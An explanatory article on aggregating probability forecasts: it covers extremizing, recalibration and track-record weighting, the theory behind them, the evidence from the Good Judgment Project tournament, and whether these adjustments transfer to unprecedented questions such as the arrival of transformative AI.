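# Do extremizing and recalibration of aggregate forecasts carry over to unprecedented technology questions?

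## What do extremizing, recalibration and track-record weighting do?

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. When several people forecast the same event, combining their forecasts into one aggregate usually gives a better prediction than most of them made individually. Researchers have found that they can often improve the aggregate further in three ways. Extremizing pushes it toward 0% or 100%, recalibration corrects it with a function fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, and track-record weighting gives more weight to people whose past forecasts scored well.

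Researchers tuned these adjustments mostly on questions about international politics that resolved within weeks or months. People now also want crowd forecasts of unprecedented events, such as the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did). Whether the adjustments help there depends on how they change a forecast and where their parameter values come from.

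### Calibration and scores

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) gives an example from ice hockey, in which a forecaster who gives the home team a 40% chance in a set of games is calibrated if the home team wins 40% of them. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell one game from another. Home teams won 53% of National Hockey League games in the 2020–21 season, so someone who said 53% before every game would have been calibrated but no help in judging which games the home team was more likely to win. It is also possible to separate true propositions from false ones perfectly and be very badly calibrated, for example by giving every true proposition a 2% chance and every false one a 1% chance.

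Scoring rules combine both abilities into one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Some organisations add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gives 0.18 for a 70% forecast when the event happens.

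The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. For the 70% forecast, it is 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The log score differs most from the Brier score at extreme probabilities. Going from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by about 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. Metaculus, another online forecasting platform, flips the sign so that higher is better. In a football example from *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster gives Brazil a 0% chance of winning a match that it wins. The forecaster gets the worst possible Brier score, which is finite, and an infinite penalty on the log score.

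The Brier and log scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Many natural-looking scoring rules lack this property. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes a meteorologist whose pay is the probability she gave to whatever happened. She earns the most on average by announcing 100% whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not. Under a proper score, pushing a calibrated forecast toward 100% makes the score worse on average, so wherever extremizing has reliably improved scores, the aggregate must have been too cautious.

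### Three averages

Suppose five people give an event 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The mean is 74%. The median, the middle value, is 70%.

The geometric mean of odds uses the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the five forecasts become 1.5, 2.33, 2.33, 4 and 9. Their product is 294, and the fifth root of 294 is about 3.12, which corresponds to a probability of 75.7%. The same calculation is easier to follow in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale 50% is zero and certainty is infinitely far away. The five forecasts become 0.41, 0.85, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. Their ordinary average is 1.14, which converts back to 75.7%.

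The choice of average hardly matters when forecasts are this close together, but it matters a great deal near 0% and 100%. If one person says 50% and another says 1%, the mean is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%. If the second person says 0.01% instead, the mean barely moves, to 25.0%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. This sensitivity is useful if the second person has good information, but harmful if they are merely overconfident.

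There is also a theoretical argument for averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds. If a piece of news doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean doubles too, so a group gets the same answer whether it combines its forecasts before or after the news. The mean of probabilities lacks this property but has other attractive ones, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that no method has them all. In practice, Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, while Good Judgment Open plots the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts.

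### Extremizing

The usual extremizing formula takes an aggregate forecast p and returns

$$t = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where a is the extremizing factor. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace it back to work from 1978 and show what it amounts to. Divide t by 1 − t. The denominators cancel, and what remains is

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^a \quad\text{so}\quad \log\frac{t}{1-t} = a \cdot \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

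The formula multiplies the log odds by a. A factor of 1 changes nothing, a factor above 1 moves the forecast away from 50%, and a factor between 0 and 1 moves it toward 50%.

| Forecast | a = 0.5 | a = 1.5 | a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 45% | 35% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| 90% | 75% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

For the five forecasters, extremizing with a = 2.5 raises the log odds from 1.14 to 2.84, and so the probability from 75.7% to 94.5%. The odds rise from roughly 3 to 1 to roughly 17 to 1, higher than any member of the group gave. That can be reasonable if the five hold different pieces of evidence, since a person who knew all of it would be surer than any of them. But the risk is large. If the event happens, extremizing improves the Brier score from 0.059 to 0.003. If it does not, the Brier score worsens from 0.57 to 0.89,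 and the log score from 1.42 to 2.90.

The standard formula moves forecasts away from 50%, but 50% is not the right starting point, or pivot, for every question. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen something that makes rain likelier than usual, so extremizing should raise the forecast. With an extremizing factor of a = 2.5, a pivot of 50% lowers it to 11%, while a pivot of 20% raises it to 49%. Two analysts who agree on the forecasts and the factor can therefore move the aggregate in opposite directions because they disagree about the probability before seeing any evidence.

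### Recalibration

A more general correction multiplies the log odds and then adds a constant:

$$\log\frac{t}{1-t} = a \cdot \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The constant b shifts every forecast in the same direction. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a forecast of 75.7% falls to 65.4% and one of 50% falls to 37.8%. This would help correct a crowd that habitually overestimates the chance that things will happen. Extremizing from 50% is the special case where b is zero, and extremizing from another pivot sets b to (1 − a) times the log odds of the pivot. Machine-learning researchers call the two-parameter version Platt scaling, and *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) points out that it generalizes extremizing. The system described in that paper runs several language-model agents on each question and applies Platt scaling as its last step, because language models tend to hedge toward 50%.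 *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier score of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes/no questions.

Analysts fit a and b to resolved questions, choosing the pair that would have given the best average score. Guthrie and Franck explain that the shift, b, brings the average forecast into line with how often the events happened, while the multiplier, a, spreads the forecasts out or pulls them in depending on how well they separated events from non-events. Baron and colleagues left out the shift because their forecasters gave probabilities for both "yes" and "no", and chose the a that minimised the average Brier score over 80 questions.

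They did not fit a separate a to each question because, in hindsight, the best a would have been negative where the crowd leaned the wrong way and enormous where it leaned the right way. A fitted a is therefore a compromise across a particular mix of surprising and unsurprising outcomes. In other data they found mixes for which the best a was below 1, presumably because those forecasts were already too extreme.

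### Weighting by track record

Track-record weighting changes how much each person counts before any correction to the aggregate. A simple version averages log odds with a weight for each forecaster:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{B_i}$$

Here L<sub>i</sub> is a forecaster's log odds on the current question and B<sub>i</sub> is that person's average Brier score on earlier ones. Suppose four of the five forecasters have averaged 0.20 and one has averaged 0.10, so that person counts double. The aggregate rises from 75.7% to 78.8% if the better forecaster is the one who said 90%, and falls to 73.4% if it is the one who said 60%.

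Other formulas increase a forecaster's weight more steeply as their record improves, and an analyst can choose among them by checking which would have done best on past questions. The gains can be small in practice. Metaculus used to compute a forecast that calibrated and weighted each user's predictions with a model of this general kind. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the recency-weighted median. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024.

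### The problem of transfer

The factor a, the shift b and the weights all come from questions whose answers are already known. An analyst who applies them to an open question assumes that it resembles the old ones in the respects that matter. This assumption may be wrong because the subject is different. For example, people who pool diverse evidence about elections may all be reading the same few reports about a new technology. It may also be wrong because the horizon, meaning the time between the forecast and the outcome, is ten years instead of two months.

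Extremizing corrects an aggregate that leans in the right direction but not far enough. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that when the average is on the wrong side of 50%, extremizing can push it further from the truth.

Even within one tournament, Baron and colleagues thought it unlikely that a single extremizing factor was best for every question. Self-described experts needed less extremizing than other forecasters. The researchers also expected questions with more irreducible uncertainty, which no available information could remove, to need less. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits a finer correction to a benchmark drawn from nine sources, using one multiplier and one shift for the whole benchmark plus a further shift for each source. The paper cautions that its historical calibration estimates may be optimistic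 because other forecasts of the same question can remain in the data used for fitting, so the results do not establish how the correction performs on unseen questions.

How much this matters depends on the kind of question. One question in the tournament that Baron and colleagues studied asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. This was a routine question. It resolved soon (questions in that tournament stayed open for 56 days on average), heads of government often leave office, and 87 of the first year's 102 questions resolved. Although Berlusconi's case was unique, an analyst could still check how the same crowd had done on similar questions.

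"Will transformative AI arrive by 2045?" is an unprecedented question. Nothing like it has happened, so there are no similar outcomes to check the crowd's forecasts against, and there may be none until the answer is known. The line between questions with and without precedent is not perfectly sharp. Metaculus has asked when the first humans will land on Mars, and someone could argue that the Moon landings or past deadlines for space missions are precedents. Ordinary measures of calibration are also awkward to apply to unprecedented questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018) note in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the standard ways of splitting a Brier score into calibration and other parts generally assume repeated forecasts of the same class of event, such as rain or no rain.

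*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) describes a correction that fits one pair of a and b to all the resolved questions and another pair to each kind of question, then mixes them. The pair for a given kind gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions of that kind. The weight is 90% with 450 resolved questions and 50% with 50. If no question of a kind has ever resolved, n is zero and the whole correction comes from other kinds of questions.

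## When does averaging leave forecasts too cautious?

When no similar questions have been resolved, the case for extremizing depends on another reason to think the average is too cautious. Theorists have found several such reasons, but all depend on what the forecasters know and how they use it, and under some conditions the average is already too extreme.

### Noise and holding back

Baron and colleagues trace the caution of averages to two causes. The first is noise in the individual forecasts. Because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, errors near either end of the scale can be larger toward the middle than toward the nearer end. Suppose the best forecast from all the available evidence is 90%, and three people try to estimate it. One gets it right, and the other two miss by 2 units of log odds in opposite directions, so their forecasts are 98.5%, 90% and 54.9%. The mean is 81%, but the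 median and the geometric mean of odds are both 90%. An analyst can therefore avoid this cause of caution by using either of those averages, without extremizing.

The other cause is that people hold back because they know they are missing evidence. Someone whose few facts all point to "yes" might say 70% instead of something close to 100%, because the facts she has not seen could point to "no". She may be perfectly calibrated. But if everyone in a group does this and they have all seen different facts, their average is only as confident as a typical member, even though the group knows much more. Holding back affects the median and the geometric mean of odds as much as the mean. Baron and colleagues at first suspected only noise, so they were puzzled when extremizing improved the median too.

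Their model of holding back also gives the size of the correction. Let T be the log odds that someone with all the available evidence would give. Before seeing any evidence, a forecaster thinks T is probably near 0 (a probability of 50%), with a normal distribution of variance τ² around it. Her own evidence then points to x, which equals T plus a normally distributed error of variance σ². By Bayes' theorem, her best estimate of T is

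$$E[T \mid x] = c\,x, \qquad c = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The number c lies between 0 and 1, and it is smaller when she has less of the evidence. In a large group whose errors cancel, the average of x is T, so the average forecast has log odds of cT. Extremizing multiplies this by a, and recovers T if

$$a \cdot cT = T \quad\text{so}\quad a = \frac{1}{c}$$

With c = 0.4, people whose evidence points to 90% say 71%, and an extremizing factor of 2.5 turns it back into 90%. Baron and colleagues checked the formula by simulating forecasts of events whose best probabilities ranged from 50% to 99.5%. The best factor for the median was exactly 1/c however much noise they added, while the best factor for the mean rose with the noise.

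The formula depends on the errors cancelling. If everyone has read the same report, they all have the same x, and the group knows no more than each member does. The right extremizing factor is then 1, even though every member's forecast was cautious. So caution alone does not justify extremizing. Members must also have evidence that others in the group lack.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

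Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved a result that does not depend on this model. A weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is not calibrated. It also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the overall frequency of the event.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a coin example in which averaging calibrated forecasts leaves them too cautious. A coin lands heads some unknown fraction of the time, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two people each see a different flip and forecast whether the next one will be heads. The correct probability after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so a person who saw heads says 2/3 and a person who saw tails says 1/3. If both saw heads, their average is 2/3, but the correct probability given both flips is 3/4. So heads comes up 75% of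 the time when the average is 67%, and 25% of the time when it is 33%.

To fix this, an analyst would have to move the average 1.5 times as far from 50%, in percentage points. This factor rises to 2.5 for ten people who each see one flip, and it approaches 3 for a very large group.

The proof in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, which covers forecasts of any quantity, suggests an intuitive explanation. Calibrated forecasts vary more from question to question when the forecaster knows more. Someone who knows nothing specific about rain gives the same forecast every day, while someone who knew everything would switch between 0% and 100%. An aggregate that used everyone's information would therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed member's forecasts, but averaging or taking the median reduces variation.

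Related proofs go back to 1995, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). They complicate the usual practice of recruiting forecasters with diverse views. Diversity helps when averaging estimates of a single number, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that more diversity makes an average of probabilities less sharp and possibly underconfident. The crowds with the most to gain from averaging may therefore also need the most correction afterwards.

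### How much the evidence overlaps

An analyst cannot tell from any of this how far to move a particular average. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that the forecasts alone are not enough to work it out. Suppose a basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that comes up heads. Both correctly put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best aggregate is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5. An analyst given both forecasts cannot tell which aggregate is right without knowing whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

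To study cases in between, Satopää and colleagues treat the evidence about an event as a large number of small pieces, some for and some against. The event happens if the pieces in favour outweigh the others. Each forecaster sees the balance of some of the pieces and gives the correct probability based on them. If k forecasters each have a share δ of all the evidence, any two of them have a proportion λ of their evidence in common, and the group as a whole has a share δ′, the typical best factor is

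$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta'}}$$

The factor multiplies the probit score, a scale that resembles log odds. For two forecasters who each have 30% of the evidence, it comes to:

| Proportion of evidence in common | Typical best factor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.65 |
| 50% | 1.50 |
| 90% | 1.08 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Adding more people helps only to a limited extent, because the first part of the formula can never exceed 1/λ. If each pair of people shares half their evidence, that part stays below 2 however large the group is.

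These are typical values, and the best factor for any one question can differ greatly from them. It can even be negative, because the group's evidence may point the wrong way. Satopää and colleagues proved only that, when forecasters have different amounts of information, the best factor is above 1 more often than not. That result is more useful to an analyst who adjusts hundreds of forecasts than to one who adjusts a single forecast.

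They expect the right amount of extremizing to rise with the number, diversity and expertise of the forecasters, and to fall when people collaborate, use the same sources or face a harder problem. Their view of expertise seems to contradict Baron and colleagues, who expect experts to need less extremizing because they already have more of the evidence. The model can produce either result. Suppose two people start with 10% of the evidence each and nothing in common. If each learns things the other does not know until both have 30%, the extremizing factor rises from 2.12 to 2.65. If they then learn from each other until each has 50%, while the group still has 60%, four fifths of what each knows is shared and the factor falls to 1.24. The effect of expertise therefore depends on whether it brings new evidence into the group or spreads the same evidence around.

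In a simulation in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, the best extremizing factor depended heavily on how much evidence the forecasters shared. The factor multiplies a numerical forecast's distance from its long-run mean, not its log odds. When five forecasters had entirely separate evidence and together held 80% of all the relevant information, the best factor was 5.0, and extremizing with fitted weights cut the average squared error from 0.72 for the plain mean to 0.20. When the five shared most of their evidence, the best factor was 1.3, so a factor of 5.0 would have been far too large, and the error fell only from 0.83 to 0.78.

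### The pivot

Baron and colleagues assumed that people shade their forecasts toward 50%. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) replace 50% with the prior, the probability that everyone would give before seeing any specific evidence. Each forecaster starts from the prior and moves away from it. When an analyst averages two such forecasts, the prior is counted twice, so the average stays too close to it.

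Log odds make this easy to work out. Let L₀ be the log odds of the prior and Lᵢ those of forecaster i, so that Lᵢ − L₀ measures the strength of that person's evidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is given, Bayes' theorem adds them together:

$$L = L_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}(L_i - L_0) = L_0 + k\,(\bar{L} - L_0)$$

In log odds, the best aggregate is k times as far from the prior as the average forecast is. This agrees with the basket of coins, where the prior was 50% and two forecasts of 2 to 1 combined to give 4 to 1.

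The wrong pivot can also produce a large error. In the earlier example of a region where it rains on 20% of days, two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%, and their combined forecast should be 42%. Extremizing from 50% with the same factor of 2 gives 16%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues define extremizing as moving an average further from the prior, in the direction it already leans. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast by this definition. They point out that most earlier methods either set the prior to 50% or left it out.

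### When forecasts should become less extreme

The same paper shows that the best aggregate is sometimes closer to the prior than the average is. The authors use the term anti-extremizing for adjusting the average toward the prior. One reason to do this is that forecasters may share information that the analyst lacks.

In an example adapted from the paper, two loan analysts start with no idea how often loans default. Each has seen two past loans, including one they both saw, which defaulted. The first analyst's other loan also defaulted, so she says the next one has a 3/4 chance of defaulting, by the same rule as for the coin. The second analyst's other loan did not default, so she says 1/2. The average is 62.5%, but together they have seen two defaults in three loans, so the correct forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice. If both had said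 75%, they would have seen three defaults in three loans, and the correct forecast would have been 80%. So the average of the same two people's forecasts can need extremizing on one question and anti-extremizing on another.

Averaging probabilities can also leave a forecast too far from the base rate when forecasters disagree about the direction of the evidence. If the base rate is 10% and two forecasters with independent evidence say 2% and 40%, the mean is 21%. The formula for adding evidence gives 10.9%, because the strong evidence against the event almost cancels the evidence for it. The mean gives the evidence against the event too little weight, since 2% and 10% are close together on the probability scale but far apart in log odds. The geometric mean of odds is 10.4%, which is slightly too close to the base rate. So whether an aggregate needs extremizing also depends on which average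 the analyst started with.

The journal version of *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* reports that the best-fitting method anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. It did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. These figures may not carry over to human crowds. In the working paper, the forecasters were three machine-learning models trained on the same records of about a million mortgages or 73,000 used cars, so they shared much of their information. The records also supplied a base rate.

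### A factor for the worst case

Neyman and Roughgarden instead consider an analyst who does not know how the experts' information overlaps. They ask which rule does best if an adversary who knows the rule chooses the least favourable arrangement of information. They score a rule by how much it reduces squared error compared with stating the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve.

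No rule can guarantee an improvement if the adversary can choose any arrangement, so Neyman and Roughgarden restrict the choice with a condition called projective substitutes. Roughly, each new piece of evidence must add less when more is already known. More exactly, when any two groups of experts both learn what one further expert knows, the first group must be able to predict what the second group then believes at least as well as it could predict the second group's belief before.

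Under this condition, they proved that an analyst who knows the prior should move the average away from it. These are the factors, with the share of the possible improvement that each method guarantees:

| Number of experts | One expert at random | Plain average | Extremized average | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

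The factor approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. It stays this low because the rule has to work both for experts with the same information, who need a factor of 1, and for experts with independent information, who may need a factor as large as the size of the group. The guarantee becomes small in large groups. With 50 experts, it is about 5% of the possible improvement, compared with 4% for the plain average. Actual performance may be much better, since the guarantee covers the worst case and real forecasters' information is not chosen to produce it.

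Neyman and Roughgarden proved that, with two experts, an analyst who sees only the forecasts and does not know the prior cannot get a better guarantee than the plain average gives. The theorem therefore does not support moving an average away from 50% when 50% is a default rather than a known prior.

The theorem also concerns the mean of numerical forecasts, such as economic growth rates, and its factor multiplies the average's distance from the prior on the original scale. If the prior is 10% and the average is 30%, a factor of 1.73 gives about 45%. But if the prior is 50% and the average is 90%, it gives 119%, which is above the maximum possible probability. Forecasters have since applied 1.73 to log odds instead, including on Metaculus questions. This keeps the results between 0% and 100%, but the theorem does not cover this use.

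### Evidence that matters only together

The projective substitutes condition can fail in ordinary situations. In Neyman and Roughgarden's simplest example, two experts each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. One bit alone is useless, so both experts say 50%, even though they could predict the outcome with certainty by sharing their bits. Extremizing neither helps nor hurts here, because 50% corresponds to log odds of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero.

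Extremizing does harm in a slightly different case. Suppose the question is whether exactly one of two firms will bid for a contract, and each firm independently has a 30% chance of bidding. The prior is 42%. An insider at each firm learns that her own firm will bid, so each forecasts 70%, the chance that the other firm won't. Both insiders are calibrated, they have entirely separate information, and both have moved in the same direction from a shared prior. An extremizing factor of 2.5, applied from 50%, raises the aggregate to 89%. But both firms will bid, so there cannot be exactly one bidder.

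Separate information is therefore not enough to justify extremizing, because it must also be additive. This is most doubtful for questions that depend on several developments combining in a particular way.

### The break-even frequency

An analyst who is unsure whether the conditions hold can ask how often the event would have to happen for extremizing to pay off. Suppose the original forecast is p, the extremized forecast is t, and events of this kind happen with frequency q. The average Brier scores are equal when

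$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-t)^2 + (1-q)t^2$$

Multiplying out leaves p² − 2qp = t² − 2qt, and so

$$q = \frac{p+t}{2}$$

The break-even frequency for the Brier score is just the midpoint between the two forecasts. For the log score, the averages are equal when

$$q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p) = q\ln t + (1-q)\ln(1-t)$$

which gives

$$q = \frac{\ln\frac{1-t}{1-p}}{\ln\frac{1-t}{1-p} + \ln\frac{p}{t}}$$

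Take a forecast of 10% and an extremizing factor of 2. The odds go from 1 in 9 to 1 in 81, so t is 1.2%. The midpoint is 5.6%. In the formula for the log score, the numerator is 0.093 and the other term in the denominator is 2.104, which gives 4.2%. The extremized forecast wins only if such events happen less often than this. The same calculation for other forecasts, all with a factor of 2, gives:

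| Original forecast | Extremized forecast | Break-even, log score | Break-even, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 22.2% | 22.8% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 64.7% | 64.6% |

For the forecast of 60%, the event must happen more often than the break-even frequency. The formulas work for any pair of forecasts, whatever pivot the analyst used to move between them.

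The Brier and log scores differ most when the forecast is already low. If events given 10% happen 5% of the time, extremizing the forecast to 1.2% improves the Brier score and worsens the log score. If 10% was right, extremizing worsens the log score by 0.127 per question on average, but if 1.2% was right, it improves the score by only 0.066. In the same two cases, the Brier score worsens and improves by an equal 0.0077.

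It takes many outcomes to tell which side of the break-even frequency a crowd is on. If a crowd said 10% on each of 50 questions and 10% was exactly right, there would still be an 11% chance that two or fewer of the events happened. That would put the frequency at 4% or below, which would seem to favour extremizing.

### What an analyst has to assume

To justify extremizing without past outcomes, an analyst has to assume that:

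- The forecasters have separate information, and the pieces add up. It is possible to estimate how much their information overlaps from forecasts alone, as *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* points out, but only if the same people have forecast many questions.
- No error pushes everyone in the same direction. Extremizing makes a shared misconception worse. Baron and colleagues thought it plausible that errors were equally likely on both sides, but called for ways to test it.
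- Each forecaster is calibrated. Overconfidence works against holding back, so a group of overconfident people may need a factor of 1 or less. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that an analyst can recalibrate each person's forecasts before combining them, which in practice usually takes a record of that person's past forecasts.
- The analyst knows the pivot. Historical frequencies can supply one for rain in Phoenix. For an event that has never happened there is no such frequency, and the forecasters may not even have started from the same probability.

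## How much did extremizing gain in geopolitical tournaments?

An analyst with enough resolved questions can extremize past forecasts and check whether the scores improve, without assuming that forecasters hold separate evidence or that their errors cancel. Most of the evidence that extremizing improves scores comes from one forecasting tournament, which the US government ran from 2011 to 2015.

### The tournament

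The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, held the tournament as part of its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about international politics. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

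*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, mostly American men, who were paid a small amount regardless of accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training. For the second year, they put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, called superforecasters, in elite teams. In the first year, 1,973 people answered an average of 47 questions each. Questions stayed open for an average of 56 days in the first year and 102 days over both years, and the longest was open for 418 days.

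Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, writes that a superforecaster told him IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The tournament therefore shows little about extremizing a forecast of 1% or 2%.

The project's official forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These margins do not measure the value of extremizing alone, because the project also selected, trained and organised its forecasters, gave some more weight than others and discounted old forecasts. Measuring the effect of extremizing requires comparing the same forecasts with and without it.

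### The best factors in the first year

Baron and colleagues made this comparison on 80 two-option questions from the first year. Forecasters rated their own expertise on each question, and the researchers split them into a more expert half and a less expert half. They averaged each half's forecasts in two ways, reducing a forecast's weight each day until the forecaster updated it. Then they searched for the extremizing factor that gave the lowest average Brier score.

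| Forecasters | Average | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after | An average of 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 82% |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 93% |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 88% |

Extremizing reduced the Brier score by 9% for the experts' median forecast and by 29% for the less expert half's mean forecast. Before extremizing, the experts scored better than the less expert half, and the median scored better than the mean. Extremizing reversed both rankings.

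The experts needed a smaller extremizing factor, as Baron and colleagues had predicted. In their model, forecasters move their estimates toward 50% to allow for information they might be missing. Under that model, the best factors for the median imply that the experts kept 56% of their log odds after this adjustment, and the less expert forecasters kept 43%. The less expert forecasts were also noisier, perhaps because those people differed more in what they had read. This noise would help explain why their average gained most from extremizing.

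Mellers and colleagues found that the volunteers were slightly overconfident as individuals. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. The volunteers' separate evidence must have been valuable enough to outweigh this overconfidence when their forecasts were combined.

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) also analyzed the project's data, using forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. Their formula, which averages forecasts in log odds and then extremizes the result, did better than several widely used alternatives. The extremizing factor that gave the best Brier score lay between 1.16 and 3.92. That range is too wide to be much use for a single forecast, because a 70% forecast would become 73% at the low end and 97% at the high end.

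*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) reports Tetlock's finding that an accurate algorithm would lower a diverse group's 30% forecast to 15% or 10%. This rule of thumb corresponds to extremizing factors of 2.0 and 2.6, which fall inside the range.

### Where the gains come from

A lower Brier score does not reveal which fault in the forecasts extremizing has corrected. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, separated three faults:

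- Bias is a systematic error, such as overestimating the chance of change.
- Noise is random error, which arises when people respond to things that have no bearing on the outcome.
- Lack of information means that a forecast reflects only part of the relevant evidence.

They fitted a statistical model of these faults to four years of the project's forecasts on yes/no questions open for at most 180 days. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. They used the model to estimate how much each fault contributed to the gap between an aggregate's Brier score and a typical individual's.

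Averaging the probabilities that untrained individuals gave 30 days before a question resolved improved the Brier score by a net 0.05. Noise reduction improved the score by 0.07, but the average was too close to 50% and lost information, which worsened it by 0.02. Averaging probit scores instead removed the noise with almost none of this loss. It did not reduce the bias or combine the forecasters' separate evidence, so extremizing could still improve the forecast.

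The researchers tested two methods that extremize. One, the regularized Bayesian aggregator, was the most accurate of the statistical methods that need no past outcomes. It uses the disagreement among forecasters to estimate how much of their evidence is separate, then usually moves the probit average away from a prior, which the researchers set at 50%. About half of its gain came from reducing noise, and the rest came from reducing bias and combining information. Prediction markets did better still in the second year, the only one in which the researchers could make a fair comparison.

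The other method was recalibration. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues combined it with extra weight for recent forecasts and for people who had scored well or updated often. Recalibration accounted for nearly all of the combined method's reduction in bias and most of its gain in information, while the weights mainly reduced noise. Recalibrating an unweighted average did about as well as the more complicated combinations.

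The source of the gain changed with the horizon, even within the 60 days the analysis covered. The Bayesian aggregator gained more from combining information when the outcome was close, and more from correcting bias when it was further away. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues suggest that few people have private insight into distant events, and that differences in information appear only as news arrives. If so, the usual argument for extremizing, that forecasters hold different information, was already weaker two months before the outcome, and extremizing still worked because individual forecasts were too close to 50%. An analyst can detect this bias only by comparing a crowd's forecasts with outcomes.

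### Teams and superforecasters

People who work together share evidence, so the theory of missing information implies that the average of their forecasts needs less extremizing. To test this, the researchers formed crowds of ten with different numbers of people from the same team. The Bayesian aggregator did better than the probit average when most of the crowd had worked alone, but worse when almost everyone came from the same team. In those crowds, it treated some of the disagreement within the team as a sign of separate evidence, when most of it was noise.

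For superforecasters, the differences between the aggregation methods were small and not statistically significant. A simple average of their forecasts did as well as methods fitted to past results, except shortly before the outcome. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues conclude that superforecasters' remaining disagreements were mostly noise and that averaging their forecasts was the best approach.

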